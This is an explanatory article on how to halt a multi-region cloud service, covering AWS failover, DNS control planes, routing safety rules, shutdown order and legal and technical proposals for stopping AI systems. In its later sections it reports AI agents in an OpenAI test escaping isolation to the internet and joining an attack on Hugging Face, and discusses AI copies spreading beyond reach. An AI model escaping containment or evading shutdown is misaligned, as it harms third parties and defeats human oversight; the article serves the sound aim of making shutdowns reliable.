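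Each component also has to store the order, so that a restart or a lost connection doesn't cancel it. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* recommends that a system that receives implausible settings keep using its previous ones until a person approves the change. This works like failing open if the last valid setting was "serve", but keeps the service off if it was "stop". Google also recommends a "Big Red Button", a simple action prepared in advance that reverses a harmful change or stops whatever is happening.

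Some components never receive the order to halt. Suppose a proxy loses contact with its control plane at noon, and the operator orders a halt at one o'clock. A proxy that keeps serving without contact will still be handling traffic after the order. But if it stops whenever it loses contact, an accident like Facebook's can take down the whole service.

As a compromise, the operator could give each proxy a permit to serve that expires unless the control plane renews it. If the permit lasts eight hours and the control plane renews it every hour, a proxy that loses contact has between seven and eight hours left. Proxies would then keep serving through a control plane failure of up to seven hours, long enough to cover the time facebook.com was missing. Connected proxies would follow a stop order as soon as it arrived, and the others would stop within eight hours of losing contact. RFC 8767's limit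 of one to three days on using expired DNS answers works in much the same way.

Eight hours may be far too long if an intruder controls the service. With a ten-minute permit, renewed every minute, cut-off proxies stop within ten minutes, but any control plane failure longer than that takes down the shop everywhere. An attacker who can block the renewals can also take it down. The operator has to decide whether it would be worse for the service to keep running when it should stop or to stop when it should keep running, and the right choice for an online shop may be wrong for a hospital's records or a powerful AI model.

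The components also need to confirm who sent an order, or anyone could shut the service down. A digital signature can do this, but the people who hold the signing key must be able to use it while the service's own network is down. Otherwise they could be locked out, as Facebook's engineers were.

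## Who can still change the routing when a region is dark

A cloud customer can lose access to its own controls, much as Facebook's engineers did. Providers answer DNS queries and forward requests from hundreds of places, but they often accept changes to the routing settings in only one region. If that region goes dark, traffic keeps moving between the others according to the last settings, and the customer may be unable to change them.

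Suppose example.com runs on AWS and region A is Northern Virginia, which AWS calls us-east-1. Route 53 answers queries and runs health checks worldwide, so it directs users to B and C when A loses power. But the operator normally has to go through A to edit or delete a DNS record.

### Why failover runs on the data plane

A failover system has to work when something else is broken. AWS compares it to a backup generator, which is useless if it needs utility power to start. A test can miss this fault because utility power is usually on during the test.

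The most dependable design needs no changes during a failure, a property engineers call static stability. DNS failover is statically stable because the operator enters the addresses of all three regions in advance. AWS's *Rely on the data plane and not the control plane during recovery* (2022) advises customers to depend on DNS failover rather than on changes to their routing policies. An operator who plans to log in during an outage and set A's weight to zero is depending on the control plane. AWS re:Post's *Reducing Control Plane Dependencies in US-EAST-1*, a customer guide, lists this as a common mistake, along with turning down a Global Accelerator traffic dial by hand.

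Static stability also means having load balancers and databases ready in the other regions. AWS creates a DNS record for each new load balancer, so creating one depends on Route 53's control plane in Northern Virginia. If A goes dark, a company with only a backup in B may be unable to build what it needs there. Losing Northern Virginia can therefore delay a recovery as well as a shutdown, but a service that already runs in B and C doesn't need to build anything to recover.

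AWS put Route 53's control plane in a single region to keep DNS records consistent and durable. If two regions accepted edits and lost contact, an operator could delete B's record in one while a program changed B's address in the other, leaving Route 53 with two conflicting versions. When one region handles every edit, the edits form a single sequence. The data plane can answer queries from a copy of the result, even a slightly old one.

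### Where AWS accepts changes

AWS's *Edge network global service guidance* lists where the control planes for its traffic services are located. The table also includes the permissions system and the routing switches.

| What the operator wants to change | Where AWS accepts the change | What continues if that region is dark |
|---|---|---|
| Public DNS records and health checks | Northern Virginia | DNS answers, health checks and failover |
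| Settings and firewall rules of CloudFront, AWS's CDN | Northern Virginia | Serving pages under the existing rules |
| Permissions | Northern Virginia | Checking requests against the existing permissions |
| Global Accelerator's dials and weights | Oregon | Routing with the existing dials and weights |
| The set-up of routing switches | Oregon | Turning existing switches on and off |

Newer services follow the same pattern. Route 53 Global Resolver, which looks up names for customers, works in several regions, but customers must go through Ohio to change its settings, according to AWS's *Welcome*.

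According to AWS's *Amazon Route 53 concepts*, Northern Virginia handles every change to a domain registered through Route 53. An operator who can't edit DNS records there also can't point the domain at another company's name servers. An operator using a different registrar could make the change, but resolvers can cache the old list of name servers for two days.

Permissions affect the most services, because AWS checks every operation against rules stored in Identity and Access Management (IAM). Each region has its own read-only copy of these rules. If region B loses contact with Northern Virginia, AWS expects long-term access keys to keep working there indefinitely, and customers can get new temporary credentials for at least 24 hours. But they may be unable to add or remove permissions, and recent changes may not have reached B. A rule that denies everyone access to an AI model on Bedrock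 might therefore not take effect, and B and C would keep serving the model to everyone who already had permission. The operator might also be unable to cancel a stolen key.

Northern Virginia also has the worst outage record of any AWS region. *A Year of AWS Outages* (Schmidt, 2026) cites figures from StatusGator, which monitors status pages. The region had 10 major outages in 2025, with almost 34 hours of downtime, nearly three times as much as the next worst region. Services that belong to no single region had another 12 outages and 32 hours of downtime. As of July 2026, the four latest outages for which AWS had published a summary were all in Northern Virginia.

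If only the control plane of IAM or Route 53 failed, example.com would stay online and could still fail over, but its operator couldn't change anything. Schmidt's warning that running in several regions gives no protection when either service fails is too strong in that case.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

The largest of those outages began when two automated processes emptied the DNS record for DynamoDB, a database service that many customers and many of AWS's own systems use. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how this happened. All times here are Pacific.

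DynamoDB's DNS automation has two parts. A program called the Planner regularly saves a new plan specifying which load balancers should receive traffic and in what proportions. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, apply the latest plan by updating Route 53. Each copy runs in a different zone so updates continue if one fails.

On the night of October 19, one Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and started to apply it, but ran into unusual delays. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere, then began to delete plans much older than that one. At the same moment, the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address in the region and replaced the new plan with its old one, because it had checked the plan's age only once, at the start. The faster Enactor then deleted the old plan while it was in use,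 which removed every address from the record.

The record went empty at 11:48 PM. The database servers were intact, but new connections to them began failing immediately. The automation couldn't repair the record because deleting the active plan had left every Enactor unable to apply another. Engineers traced the problem to DNS by 12:38 AM and restored all the records by 2:25. Customers could connect again between 2:25 and 2:40, as cached answers expired.

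One empty DNS record kept new users out of a huge system for more than two and a half hours, so removing a name can be a powerful way to stop a service. But the empty record affected only one region. Customers with copies of their tables in other regions could still use them, though those copies fell behind on changes from Northern Virginia until the repair.

The outage also caused the system that manages AWS's rented servers to gradually lose its links to the physical machines that host them. Servers that were already running stayed up, but the system had to restore its link to a machine before it could process further changes there, such as a shutdown. Some customers may therefore have been unable to stop servers that were running normally for part of the night. The last links were restored at 5:28 AM.

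Sign-ins failed beyond Northern Virginia. Until 1:25 AM, customers got errors opening the management console in other regions if they used their account's root credential or a company login that went through AWS's general sign-in address. In every region, customers of Redshift, AWS's data warehouse, couldn't run queries with IAM user credentials, because a defect made Redshift contact Northern Virginia to look up user groups.

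Customers couldn't open a support case either. AWS's Support Center had moved to another region as planned, but a system that holds account data returned invalid answers, and the Support Center turned away legitimate users until 2:40 AM. AWS had designed the Support Center to carry on without that system if it got no successful response, but had not planned for wrong answers that looked successful.

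Sign-in trouble recurred a year later, when an incident on November 15, 2026 also affected IAM Identity Center, AWS's single sign-on service. outages.live's *Increased Connectivity issues in US-EAST-1 (N. Virginia)* (2026) preserves AWS's first messages about it. Seyfferth (2026), in *AWS meldet Verbindungsprobleme in der Region US-EAST-1*, treated the incident as a reason for companies with servers in Frankfurt to check their set-ups. Customers can reduce this risk by replicating Identity Center to several regions, which became possible in early 2026, according to AWS's *Relevant News for US-East*.

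### When engineers switched failover off

In the second half of the October outage, automatic failover made things worse. After the database recovered, AWS could start new servers again, but their network settings arrived late. Health checks for the regional Network Load Balancer tested these servers before they could communicate. Failover then removed working capacity from DNS after a failed check and restored it after the next one.

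This flapping put extra load on the health checking system, which slowed down. The delays triggered automatic failover between zones, which took more working capacity out of service. Some customers' remaining servers couldn't carry the load, so their users got connection errors.

AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM. At 9:36 AM, engineers switched off automatic failover for these load balancers, which brought all the healthy capacity back and ended the errors. They switched it on again at 2:09 PM.

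AWS has since decided to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail, much like the "change budget" in Google's handbook. It also disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault. So a provider can switch off its own automation, even globally. In the load balancer case, switching it off took 2 hours and 44 minutes from when monitoring detected the problem.

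### Changing DNS records without Northern Virginia

Five weeks after the outage, AWS introduced a way to edit DNS records while Northern Virginia is down. Customers could not do this before, according to AWS's *Amazon Route 53 announces accelerated recovery for managing public DNS records* (2025). The launch post, *Amazon Route 53 launches Accelerated recovery for managing public DNS records*, says the demand came from banks and other companies that need to redirect traffic during a regional outage.

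With accelerated recovery, Route 53 keeps a copy of the customer's DNS records in Oregon. If Northern Virginia becomes unavailable, AWS aims to let the customer change records through Oregon within about 60 minutes of detecting the problem. The feature is free but off by default, and the customer can't turn it on once the failover to Oregon has begun. AWS's *Enabling accelerated recovery for managing public DNS records* advises allowing up to several hours for set-up.

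Only some functions work during the failover. The operator of example.com could delete the records for A, B and C, but couldn't disable or invert a health check, or delete the hosted zone, which holds the domain's records. Even in normal times, the operator can't delete a zone with accelerated recovery without first turning that feature off.

Deleting the three records may also fail to stop the rerouting if the operator does it just before Northern Virginia goes dark, because Route 53 may have accepted the deletion without copying it to Oregon. The change then shows as "PENDING", and after the failover Route 53 has no record of it, so the operator has to submit it again. Only the status "INSYNC" confirms that the deletion has reached both Oregon and all of Route 53's name servers. An operator who plans to shut down A should wait for that status.

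### Routing switches and their safety rules

An operator who can't wait an hour can set up the on/off switches in AWS's Application Recovery Controller in advance. They work through health checks, as AWS's *Routing control components* explains, so no one has to edit a DNS record.

The switches run on a cluster with endpoints in five regions, and a change needs at least three of them. Any two groups of three share at least one member, so the cluster can't accept conflicting changes in separate groups. Losing Northern Virginia would leave at least four of the five regions, which is enough. AWS promises in *Amazon Region availability for routing control* that three endpoints will always be accessible, but the operator also needs working credentials and a healthy Route 53 data plane.

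Creating a switch is less dependable than using one. Creation goes through Oregon, and AWS's *Data and control planes for routing control* states that this part is not highly available. HashiCorp, a software company, adopted the switches because its existing recovery tools might have been inaccessible in a regional outage, according to an AWS customer story.

AWS's *Best practices for routing control in ARC* recommends preparing for an emergency so that changing the routing depends on few other systems. The operator should create long-lived credentials just for this purpose and keep them in a physical safe or a digital vault. The operator should also store the addresses of the five endpoints locally, because the service that lists them may be down. During the emergency, the operator should send the routing command directly to an endpoint instead of using the web console, and try another endpoint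 if the first doesn't respond.

A switch changes only DNS answers, so customers with open connections stay where they are. By default, AWS's Application Load Balancer lets them keep a connection for up to an hour. AWS suggests shortening this to about five minutes for services that need to move quickly.

Operators can add safety rules that make the cluster refuse certain changes. AWS's *Creating safety rules for routing control* describes two types:

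- An assertion rule sets a condition that must hold after every change, such as "at least one of A, B and C is on". If A and B are already off, the cluster refuses to turn off C.
- A gating rule adds a master switch. While the master switch is off, nobody can change the switches it protects, and neither can any automation.

An operator can easily override a safety rule. When the cluster refuses a change, the error message includes the rule's identifier, and the operator repeats the command with that identifier added, as AWS's *Overriding safety rules to reroute traffic* explains. If another rule then blocks the change, the operator adds its identifier too. The rules can prevent accidental changes, but they won't stop a deliberate change by someone with the credentials.

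Overriding the rule lets an operator turn off every switch, but that still doesn't halt example.com. AWS warns that turning them all off triggers Route 53's mode of last resort, which makes the service fail open.

The operator can avoid this by preparing a fourth record, with a weight of 0 and no health check, that points to a page saying the shop is closed. By the Route 53 rules described earlier, the name servers don't return this record while any of A, B or C is healthy. When all three are off, it is the only healthy record left, so every new lookup leads to the closed page. The operator could then use a gating rule to lock the switches so that automation can't turn a region back on.

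The operator has in effect made the DNS service fail closed. If all three health checks fail by mistake, customers also get the closed page, even though the shop may be working.

### Shutting down the wrong region first

Suppose an operator or an authority wants to stop example.com and cuts the power in A first, because A has half the users. With standard health checks and a 60-second TTL, resolvers that respect the TTL direct A's users to B and C within 154 seconds. This needs no one's approval and does not depend on Northern Virginia.

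Stopping B and C is now harder than it was a few minutes earlier. With accelerated recovery, the operator may have to wait an hour to delete the DNS records, plus about 90 seconds for the change to spread and the TTL to run out. That is about 24 times as long as the failover took. Without accelerated recovery, the operator has to wait until Northern Virginia recovers or AWS intervenes. A new firewall rule for CloudFront also has to wait, and a change to permissions probably does too.

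Losing region A leaves automatic failover running but removes several of the ways to stop it. This can happen even when the operator has designed the system correctly, because AWS advises customers to make recovery plans that don't depend on the control plane. The better they follow that advice, the longer their services can run while nobody can change the settings.

The operator can still stop the service in several ways. AWS's rented servers have a separate control plane in each region, so an operator with working credentials can shut down the backends in B and C one region at a time. Routing switches prepared in advance also work, provided that turning them all off leads to a closed page. Global Accelerator's controls are in Oregon, so the operator can still use them. If A were Oregon, the operator would lose those controls but could still edit DNS records.

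The problem mostly disappears if A goes dark last. If the operator deletes the records and sets the firewall rules while Northern Virginia is up, losing that region afterwards does not undo those changes, because the data planes keep applying the last settings they received, which now stop the rerouting.

### Emergency access for the provider's staff

This may apply only to customers, because a provider's engineers may have ways into their systems that the public documents don't mention. During the October outage, for example, AWS staff restored the DynamoDB record by hand when the automation couldn't, and they switched off failover that customers couldn't control. The 60-minute target for accelerated recovery is a promise to customers, and AWS's own engineers may be able to act sooner.

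But the same outage gives reasons not to rely on this. During the 2 hours and 37 minutes it took to restore the record, engineers also had to repair internal tools that the fault had broken. They had an easier job than they would in a dark region, because Northern Virginia still had power and most of its servers were running. In Facebook's 2021 outage, the emergency network went down along with the main one.

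Customers also have to reach those engineers and persuade them to act. In the first hours of the October outage, an operator who wanted help stopping a service couldn't have opened a support case. A government could go directly to AWS's management, so emergency access is more useful to it than to most customers. It would still be wise to ask before cutting the power in Northern Virginia, while the engineers' normal tools work.

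### Other ways to arrange a control plane

A provider can keep a second control plane ready in another region. Astronomer, which sells software for running scheduled data jobs, lets customers do this with a product they install themselves. If a region has several control planes and one fails, DNS automatically sends users to the others, but an administrator must always order a move to a different region.

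Astronomer's approach may be faster than AWS's accelerated recovery if an administrator is on hand, and much slower if nobody is. It also gives people more control over a deliberate shutdown. If someone cuts off Northern Virginia to freeze a service's settings, accelerated recovery may let people change them again through Oregon within the hour. That helps an intruder with stolen credentials restore deleted records as much as it helps the owner delete them. But Astronomer is a much smaller company than AWS and its product doesn't steer the public's traffic, so the comparison is weak evidence of what would work for a global DNS service.

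Having control planes in more places doesn't help if the provider refuses changes everywhere, as Microsoft did for a week after the Azure Front Door outage.

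## What must be switched off so that the service does not continue elsewhere

Anyone who wants to stop example.com, whether its operator, a cloud provider or a government, must decide what to switch off while the controls still work. Switching off region A first is usually a mistake, even though it is the obvious move.

### The argument step by step

The case against switching off a single region has two premises and two conclusions:

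1. Routing systems send each request to a backend that appears healthy and is eligible, meaning that the operator's settings allow it to receive the request.
2. Making region A dark removes only A's backends.
3. The service therefore continues while another eligible region has capacity.
4. A halt therefore has to stop every eligible backend or close every entry point.

Suppose example.com sits behind a global load balancer that uses regions A, B and C, and B's servers also have a public address left over from a test. Requests can take four paths to the backends: through the load balancer's proxies to A, B or C, and through the public address to B. Switching off A breaks only one of these paths. The service stops once every path has lost its entry point, its backend or both.

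The operator can break all four paths by closing both entry points or by stopping the backends in all three regions. The operator can also combine the two. For example, if the proxies refuse all requests and B's servers are off, no path is left, although A and C are still running. The argument's last step is therefore slightly too strict.

Some requests fail even though a healthy backend exists, for example when a program contacts only one named region. The greater danger for a halt is that Route 53 and Envoy can fail open, sending traffic to backends marked unhealthy. The operator therefore has to stop the backends, not just make them look unhealthy.

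Making A dark can also disrupt the service in other regions. If the shop's only writable database is in A, customers in B and C can look at products but can't buy them. Operators try to remove such dependencies, though, so anyone planning a halt shouldn't rely on one. If someone cuts A's network links but leaves the power on, A goes dark to users, but its servers keep running any job that needs no outside connection.

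The strongest objection is that many services cannot fail over to another region, as the Gulf outage suggested. Switching off region A completely halts a service that runs only there, until somebody restores a backup in another region. The set of eligible regions can therefore grow after the halt, so the operator also has to secure the backups.

The objection that the remaining regions would be overloaded is weaker. If regions A, B and C each run at 80% of capacity and A goes dark, B and C can still serve five requests in six, so losing A does not halt a service that is causing harm.

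Missing data limits some services more than others. A shop running in B may lack the latest orders, but a language model needs only its weights (the numbers that training produced) and the text of the request. An AI service whose weights are already in B and C can therefore continue there more easily than most shops can.

### Closing the entry points

The US government forced a halt of this kind in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of the order as 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality (Perez, *The Law of Stop*, 2026), so it withdrew both models from everyone.

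Anthropic also had to close entry points that other companies ran. On AWS alone, customers could reach Fable 5 through both Bedrock and a separate service called Claude Platform on AWS (AWS, 2026). At 9:26 p.m., AWS posted a notice that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. Pingoru preserves the notice under a heading that names only Northern Virginia, so someone who read only the heading could have thought other regions were unaffected.

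Users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The halt was therefore complete within four hours and 40 minutes of the order. How much of that time went to technical work is unclear, because the company's leaders were also arguing with the administration that day. Anthropic disagreed with the order but carried it out, so the case is not evidence of what happens when an operator resists.

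Closing the entry points did not disrupt other services. Reuters' *Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* quotes AWS as saying that Anthropic's other models were not affected. The closure was also easy to reverse. Anthropic trained a filter against the method that had worried the government, restored access in stages and had Fable 5 back worldwide on July 1.

The machines still keep running, though, and some software can work without receiving requests. In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking abilities of about 1,200 AI agents that should have been isolated from one another. Perez describes how they found a way to communicate and broke out to the open internet, where 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were making outgoing connections, so closing OpenAI's public entry points would not have stopped them.

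Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own systems without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Blocking an agent at one target protects that target, but an agent that is still running could try another.

An operator can block outgoing connections as well as incoming ones. This contains the software if the block holds, but OpenAI's agents had already escaped an environment meant to contain them.

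### Stopping the backends

Stopping the backends ends the computing, including any agents and training runs on those machines, but the operator has to find every copy. For example.com, that means the servers in A, B and C, standby servers that normally get no traffic, the nightly billing job, and any batch of model requests that a cloud platform is still processing. If the shop also has a copy on another company's cloud, the operator needs working credentials there too.

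Stopping a system abruptly can cause damage. Perez compares AI systems with process plants, where an abrupt shutdown can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut down the parts in a fixed order. In the shop, cutting power to the database while customers are paying could leave payments without orders.

| | Closing every entry point | Stopping every backend |
|---|---|---|
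| When users lose the service | Usually within minutes, up to about 45 on Azure Front Door | When the last backend stops |
| Computing | Continues | Ends |
| Software that makes outgoing connections | Continues | Ends on those machines |
| Easy to overlook | An old public address or a second load balancer | Standby servers, scheduled jobs and copies on other clouds |
| Restoring the service | Remove the rules | Restart the servers and refill the caches, which can take hours |

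Each method also limits the harm from mistakes in the other, so an operator with time should use both. A forgotten backend does less harm if users can't reach it, and a forgotten entry point is harmless if every backend behind it is off.

### An orderly shutdown of example.com

Published measurements cover only parts of such a shutdown, so most of the times below are rough estimates for a small service with a well-prepared team. They leave out the time needed to decide.

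| Step | Estimated time | Time since the start |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze automatic failover and scaling | 5 minutes | 0:05 |
| Refuse requests at the proxies and close B's public address | 10 minutes | 0:15 |
| Stop the backends in A, B and C | 15 minutes | 0:30 |
| Remove the names and addresses | 10 minutes | 0:40 |
| Confirm from outside and inside | 15 minutes | 0:55 |

The operator first switches off every program that could undo the later steps, including software that adds servers when traffic rises, replaces failed servers, promotes a standby database or restores a backup. If example.com uses reactive anycast, the operator switches that off too. The shop then has no automatic protection against a real failure, but this matters little if the shop is about to close.

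Next, the proxies refuse all requests for example.com. Customers see a message that the shop is closed, and most orders already in progress can finish. Azure Front Door used to need up to ten minutes to spread a new rule. At its slower speed after the October 2025 outage, this step would take 45 minutes and the whole shutdown an hour and a half.

The operator then stops the web servers, then the programs that run background jobs, and finally the databases, so that each part can save its work before the parts it depends on stop. The operator can do this in all three regions at the same time. If the shop uses AI agents, the operator also cancels their passwords and keys, because an agent may have used them to rent servers elsewhere. A large company would need far more than fifteen minutes. Facebook needed 110 minutes to move everything out of one data center, even with a tested plan.

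In this step, the operator shuts down the shop's own servers but leaves the regions' power on, because cutting the power to a region could also take away the controls needed for the next step, particularly in Northern Virginia.

Removing the names and addresses protects against a mistake in the earlier steps. The operator deletes the DNS records but keeps the name servers running so they can reply that the name doesn't exist. With a 60-second TTL, most resolvers drop the old address within about 90 seconds. If the company has its own prefix, the operator also withdraws its routes, and the withdrawal takes more than 400 seconds to reach the slowest tenth of networks.

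In an emergency, the operator could delete the name while adding the deny rule, but customers would then get a browser error instead of an explanation. Engineers whose tools use names under example.com might also lock themselves out.

Last, the operator tests the service from several countries, using different resolvers, and sends requests straight to each old address. If any request returns a page from the shop, the halt has failed. An expired address alone doesn't mean the halt has failed, because some resolvers may keep returning one for up to three days.

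These tests can't show whether A's backend servers are off, because a proxy refuses a request the same way whether they are running or not. So the operator also lists the running servers in every region the account can use, including regions where the shop has never had any, and checks for outgoing traffic. Repeating both checks for three days would cover the slowest resolvers and catch a forgotten backup job.

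### The same steps in a bad order

Suppose the operator stops the backends, removes the names, adds the deny rule and freezes the automation, in that order. Each of the three regions has ten servers, which can each answer 100 requests a second. Customers send 1,800 requests a second in total, so the 30 servers run at 60% of capacity. The scaling software adds servers whenever the load rises above 60%.

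The operator works through a list of the 30 servers, one region at a time. After the ten in A stop, the other 20 run at 90%, so the software starts ten new ones in B and C. The same thing happens after each of the next two regions, if the cloud has enough free servers and the software has a few minutes to react:

| Regions whose listed servers the operator has stopped | Servers running with scaling on | Servers running with scaling frozen | Requests served with scaling frozen |
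|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 | All |
| A | 30 | 20 | All |
| A and B | 30 | 10 | 1,000 of 1,800 a second |
| A, B and C | 30 | 0 | None |

The operator has stopped 30 servers, but 30 new ones that aren't on the list are serving the shop. An operator could avoid this by setting the size of each server group to zero, so that the software doesn't start replacements. This amounts to freezing the scaling first.

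The next step in this order, deleting the name, stops most customers, but those with stored addresses can still shop. The deny rule blocks them about 35 minutes after the start, rather than 15 as in the good order. Without requests, the scaling software reduces the number of servers, though often only to a set minimum of one or two per region. The freeze then keeps the remaining servers in place.

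At 55 minutes, an outside test gives the same result as in the good order, because the DNS name is gone and the proxies refuse every request. Only the list of running servers would show that part of the shop is still on. If one of those servers runs an agent, the agent could still be sending email or placing orders with suppliers.

### Registries and courts

An authority that has to act without the operator's help can turn to the registry, the organization that keeps the list of names under an ending such as .com. The registry can suspend example.com by removing it from that list, and the .com servers then reply that the name doesn't exist.

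A suspension can take up to two days to work fully, while a deletion by the operator takes 90 seconds. Resolvers keep a copy of the name server list for two days. Until that copy expires, they can skip the .com servers and get fresh addresses straight from example.com's own name servers, which are still working. By the formula for stored answers, half of the busy resolvers still have the old list after one day. If a cooperative company runs the name servers, asking it to delete the records would be much faster.

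A court can order a registry in its jurisdiction to suspend a domain name or hand it to the authorities, who can then point it at their own page. The order doesn't shut down the backends, and it doesn't directly bind a registry in a country that doesn't recognize it. If the service also has names under other countries' top-level domains, the authority needs a separate order or agreement for each.

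Services that expect such orders can keep changing their hosts. In April 2025, six agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand jointly warned about a technique called fast flux (NSA, *Fast Flux*, 2025). In its simpler form, one domain name rotates quickly through many IP addresses, which usually belong to hacked computers that pass requests on to a hidden server. In "double flux", the name servers change frequently too.

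A typical fast-flux name changes its address every three to five minutes, so if a network takes an hour to block an address, the name will have moved 12 to 20 times. Some hosting companies sell the technique as a service and ignore requests from the police. One of them also spreads its customers' domain registrations around the world.

The name itself stays the same. The agencies recommend that companies running protective DNS (resolvers that refuse to look up harmful names) block such names or redirect them to a server that investigators control. This can work faster than a registry suspension, but it affects only people who use those resolvers. Speed matters because most of the malicious activity takes place within a few days of a name's first use, so a court order could take effect too late if resolvers keep using stored lists for two days after it.

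An ordinary service with good failover shares some features with fast flux. If example.com has a short TTL and addresses on three continents, a detection program might flag it. The NSA and its partners acknowledge that content delivery networks and load balancers legitimately behave this way, and advise defenders to keep a list of known ones to avoid blocking them by mistake.

### Networks that refuse to carry the traffic

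An authority can also ask the networks that connect a service to the rest of the internet to stop accepting its routes. If example.com had its own prefix and connected through only two providers, users would lose the service within minutes of both refusing the prefix, even if the operator objected.

This is much harder if the shop uses a large cloud provider's addresses. A provider may exchange traffic directly with thousands of networks, and any network that keeps the route can still deliver packets. It would be simpler to have the provider block the shop at its proxies.

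Even a successful block leaves the servers running. If the operator has machines elsewhere with other addresses, a DNS change can send new users there within a couple of minutes. Blocking addresses one at a time therefore has the same problem as switching off regions one at a time.

### Harm to other customers

The levers differ greatly in how many other customers they affect:

| Lever | Who else loses service |
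|---|---|
| Deny rule for example.com at shared proxies | Nobody, if the rule is correct |
| Suspending example.com at the registry | Other services under the same name, such as email |
| Blocking the address 192.0.2.44 | Every customer who shares the address |
| Withdrawing 192.0.2.0/24 | Customers on all 256 addresses |
| Switching off a provider's proxies | Potentially thousands of websites |
| Cutting power to region A | Everyone who runs only in A |

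Given the last row, cutting power to A could stop many innocent companies but not example.com, the intended target, which is built to carry on in B and C. The customers who suffer most are those with no copy elsewhere. In the Gulf, they included banks.

A deny rule is probably the least harmful choice in most cases.

Even a precise halt can hurt people who depend on the service. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists two reasons why AI systems are hard to shut down: they may be distributed, and another system may have to take over critical tasks such as driving. A halt at 15 minutes' notice could kill patients if the model helps to run a hospital that has nothing to fall back on.

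### Proposals for stopping AI services in an emergency

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before Congress, treats closing the entry points and stopping the backends as separate abilities. It would require certain AI companies to be able to stop a model from producing answers, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security could order any of these actions after a serious incident.

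A company under such an order would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would then verify this through an audit, data from the system or an on-site inspection. Requiring verification is sensible because an external test can't tell an idle server from a stopped one. When writing the rules, the department would also have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and whether companies should be able to move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier model.

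The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, and companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in committee at the end of November. A company that disobeys an emergency order could face costs of up to $20 million a day.

These limits leave gaps. Somebody running a private copy of a downloadable model would probably not meet the revenue test, so the department couldn't order that copy to stop. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast points out that the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released.

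Perez argues that lawmakers rely too much on the image of a single switch. The company that made the model, the cloud provider, the customer and others each control part of an AI agent's operation, so stopping it at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain the ability to stop the agent at each of these points, and an emergency power to order a halt at the infrastructure level. For example.com's assistant, this would mean that the shop, the cloud platform and the model's developer could each stop it independently.

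Perez had two language models from different companies code about 1,400 reported incidents to find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. No stop occurred in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained in the analysis. Where a stop had been possible in principle, cases of fraud, deepfakes and similar harms mostly lacked the legal authority for it, while cases involving physical harms or agents mostly lacked the technical ability. The percentage is only a rough guide because reported incidents are not a random sample and language models did the coding.

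In these proposals, "redundancy" therefore means having more than one way to stop a system, whereas cloud engineers use the word for having more than one way to keep it running. If the shop can fail over among three regions, a single stop mechanism in one of them gives little protection.

### Finding the machines

Halting the software also requires knowing where it is running. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says the idea of a simple off switch assumes that people can recognize the danger in time, locate it in components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. The operator of example.com can meet the second condition with a complete list of servers, but nobody has such a list for an AI system that has copied itself to other people's computers.

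In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), Barnett, Scher and Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute write that shutting down an AI system is relatively straightforward technically if it runs only in data centers. If it has spread to many personal computers, they are not sure a shutdown is feasible at all.

Their suggestions include tracing the system by its internet addresses, making cloud companies verify their customers' identities, and tracking AI chips in advance. Manufacturers and distributors could already record where they send chips, but Barnett and colleagues rate tracking by hardware inside the chip as not ready, their rating for technology that has no working prototype.

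Working out who is responsible can delay a response too. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and attributing the attack emerged as a key need. OpenAI took four days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, which suggests that this concern is realistic. OpenAI had access to its own records, so an outside government might need longer.

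*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) uses "off switch" for the technical, legal and institutional means to halt the development and use of advanced AI worldwide. Such a system would include the monitoring needed to find the machines, so governments would have to build it well before an emergency.

### Shutting down the internet

If nobody can find all the copies of a dangerous AI system, a government might consider cutting the connections between them. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organization RAND, examines three ways to shut down the global internet.

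One option is for the largest backbone networks to withdraw all their routes at once. This would make nearly the entire internet unreachable, but a government would need control of most of these networks, many of which are abroad. Other networks' monitoring systems might automatically reverse or filter the changes, and a capable AI system might find routes through smaller networks.

The second is to shut down the DNS root servers. Vermeer considers this the more tractable option because nine of the twelve organizations that run them have their headquarters in the United States. Stored answers would keep names working for a while. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after a day, but it may take longer. If resolvers store lists of name servers for two days, about half of the busy ones would still have the list for .com after one day, and some keep expired answers for longer. Software that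 already has the numeric addresses it needs wouldn't have to look up any names.

The third is to disconnect the physical links. The internet has more than 1,500 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. But Vermeer judges that complete disconnection is physically impossible in any reasonable time, because satellites and private links would still connect many places.

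Shutting down the internet has the same weakness as closing the entry points to example.com, on a much larger scale. It might keep the copies from spreading or coordinating, but every copy would still be running. People would then have to find and remove them without the internet, while payments, public safety systems and industrial controls were failing.

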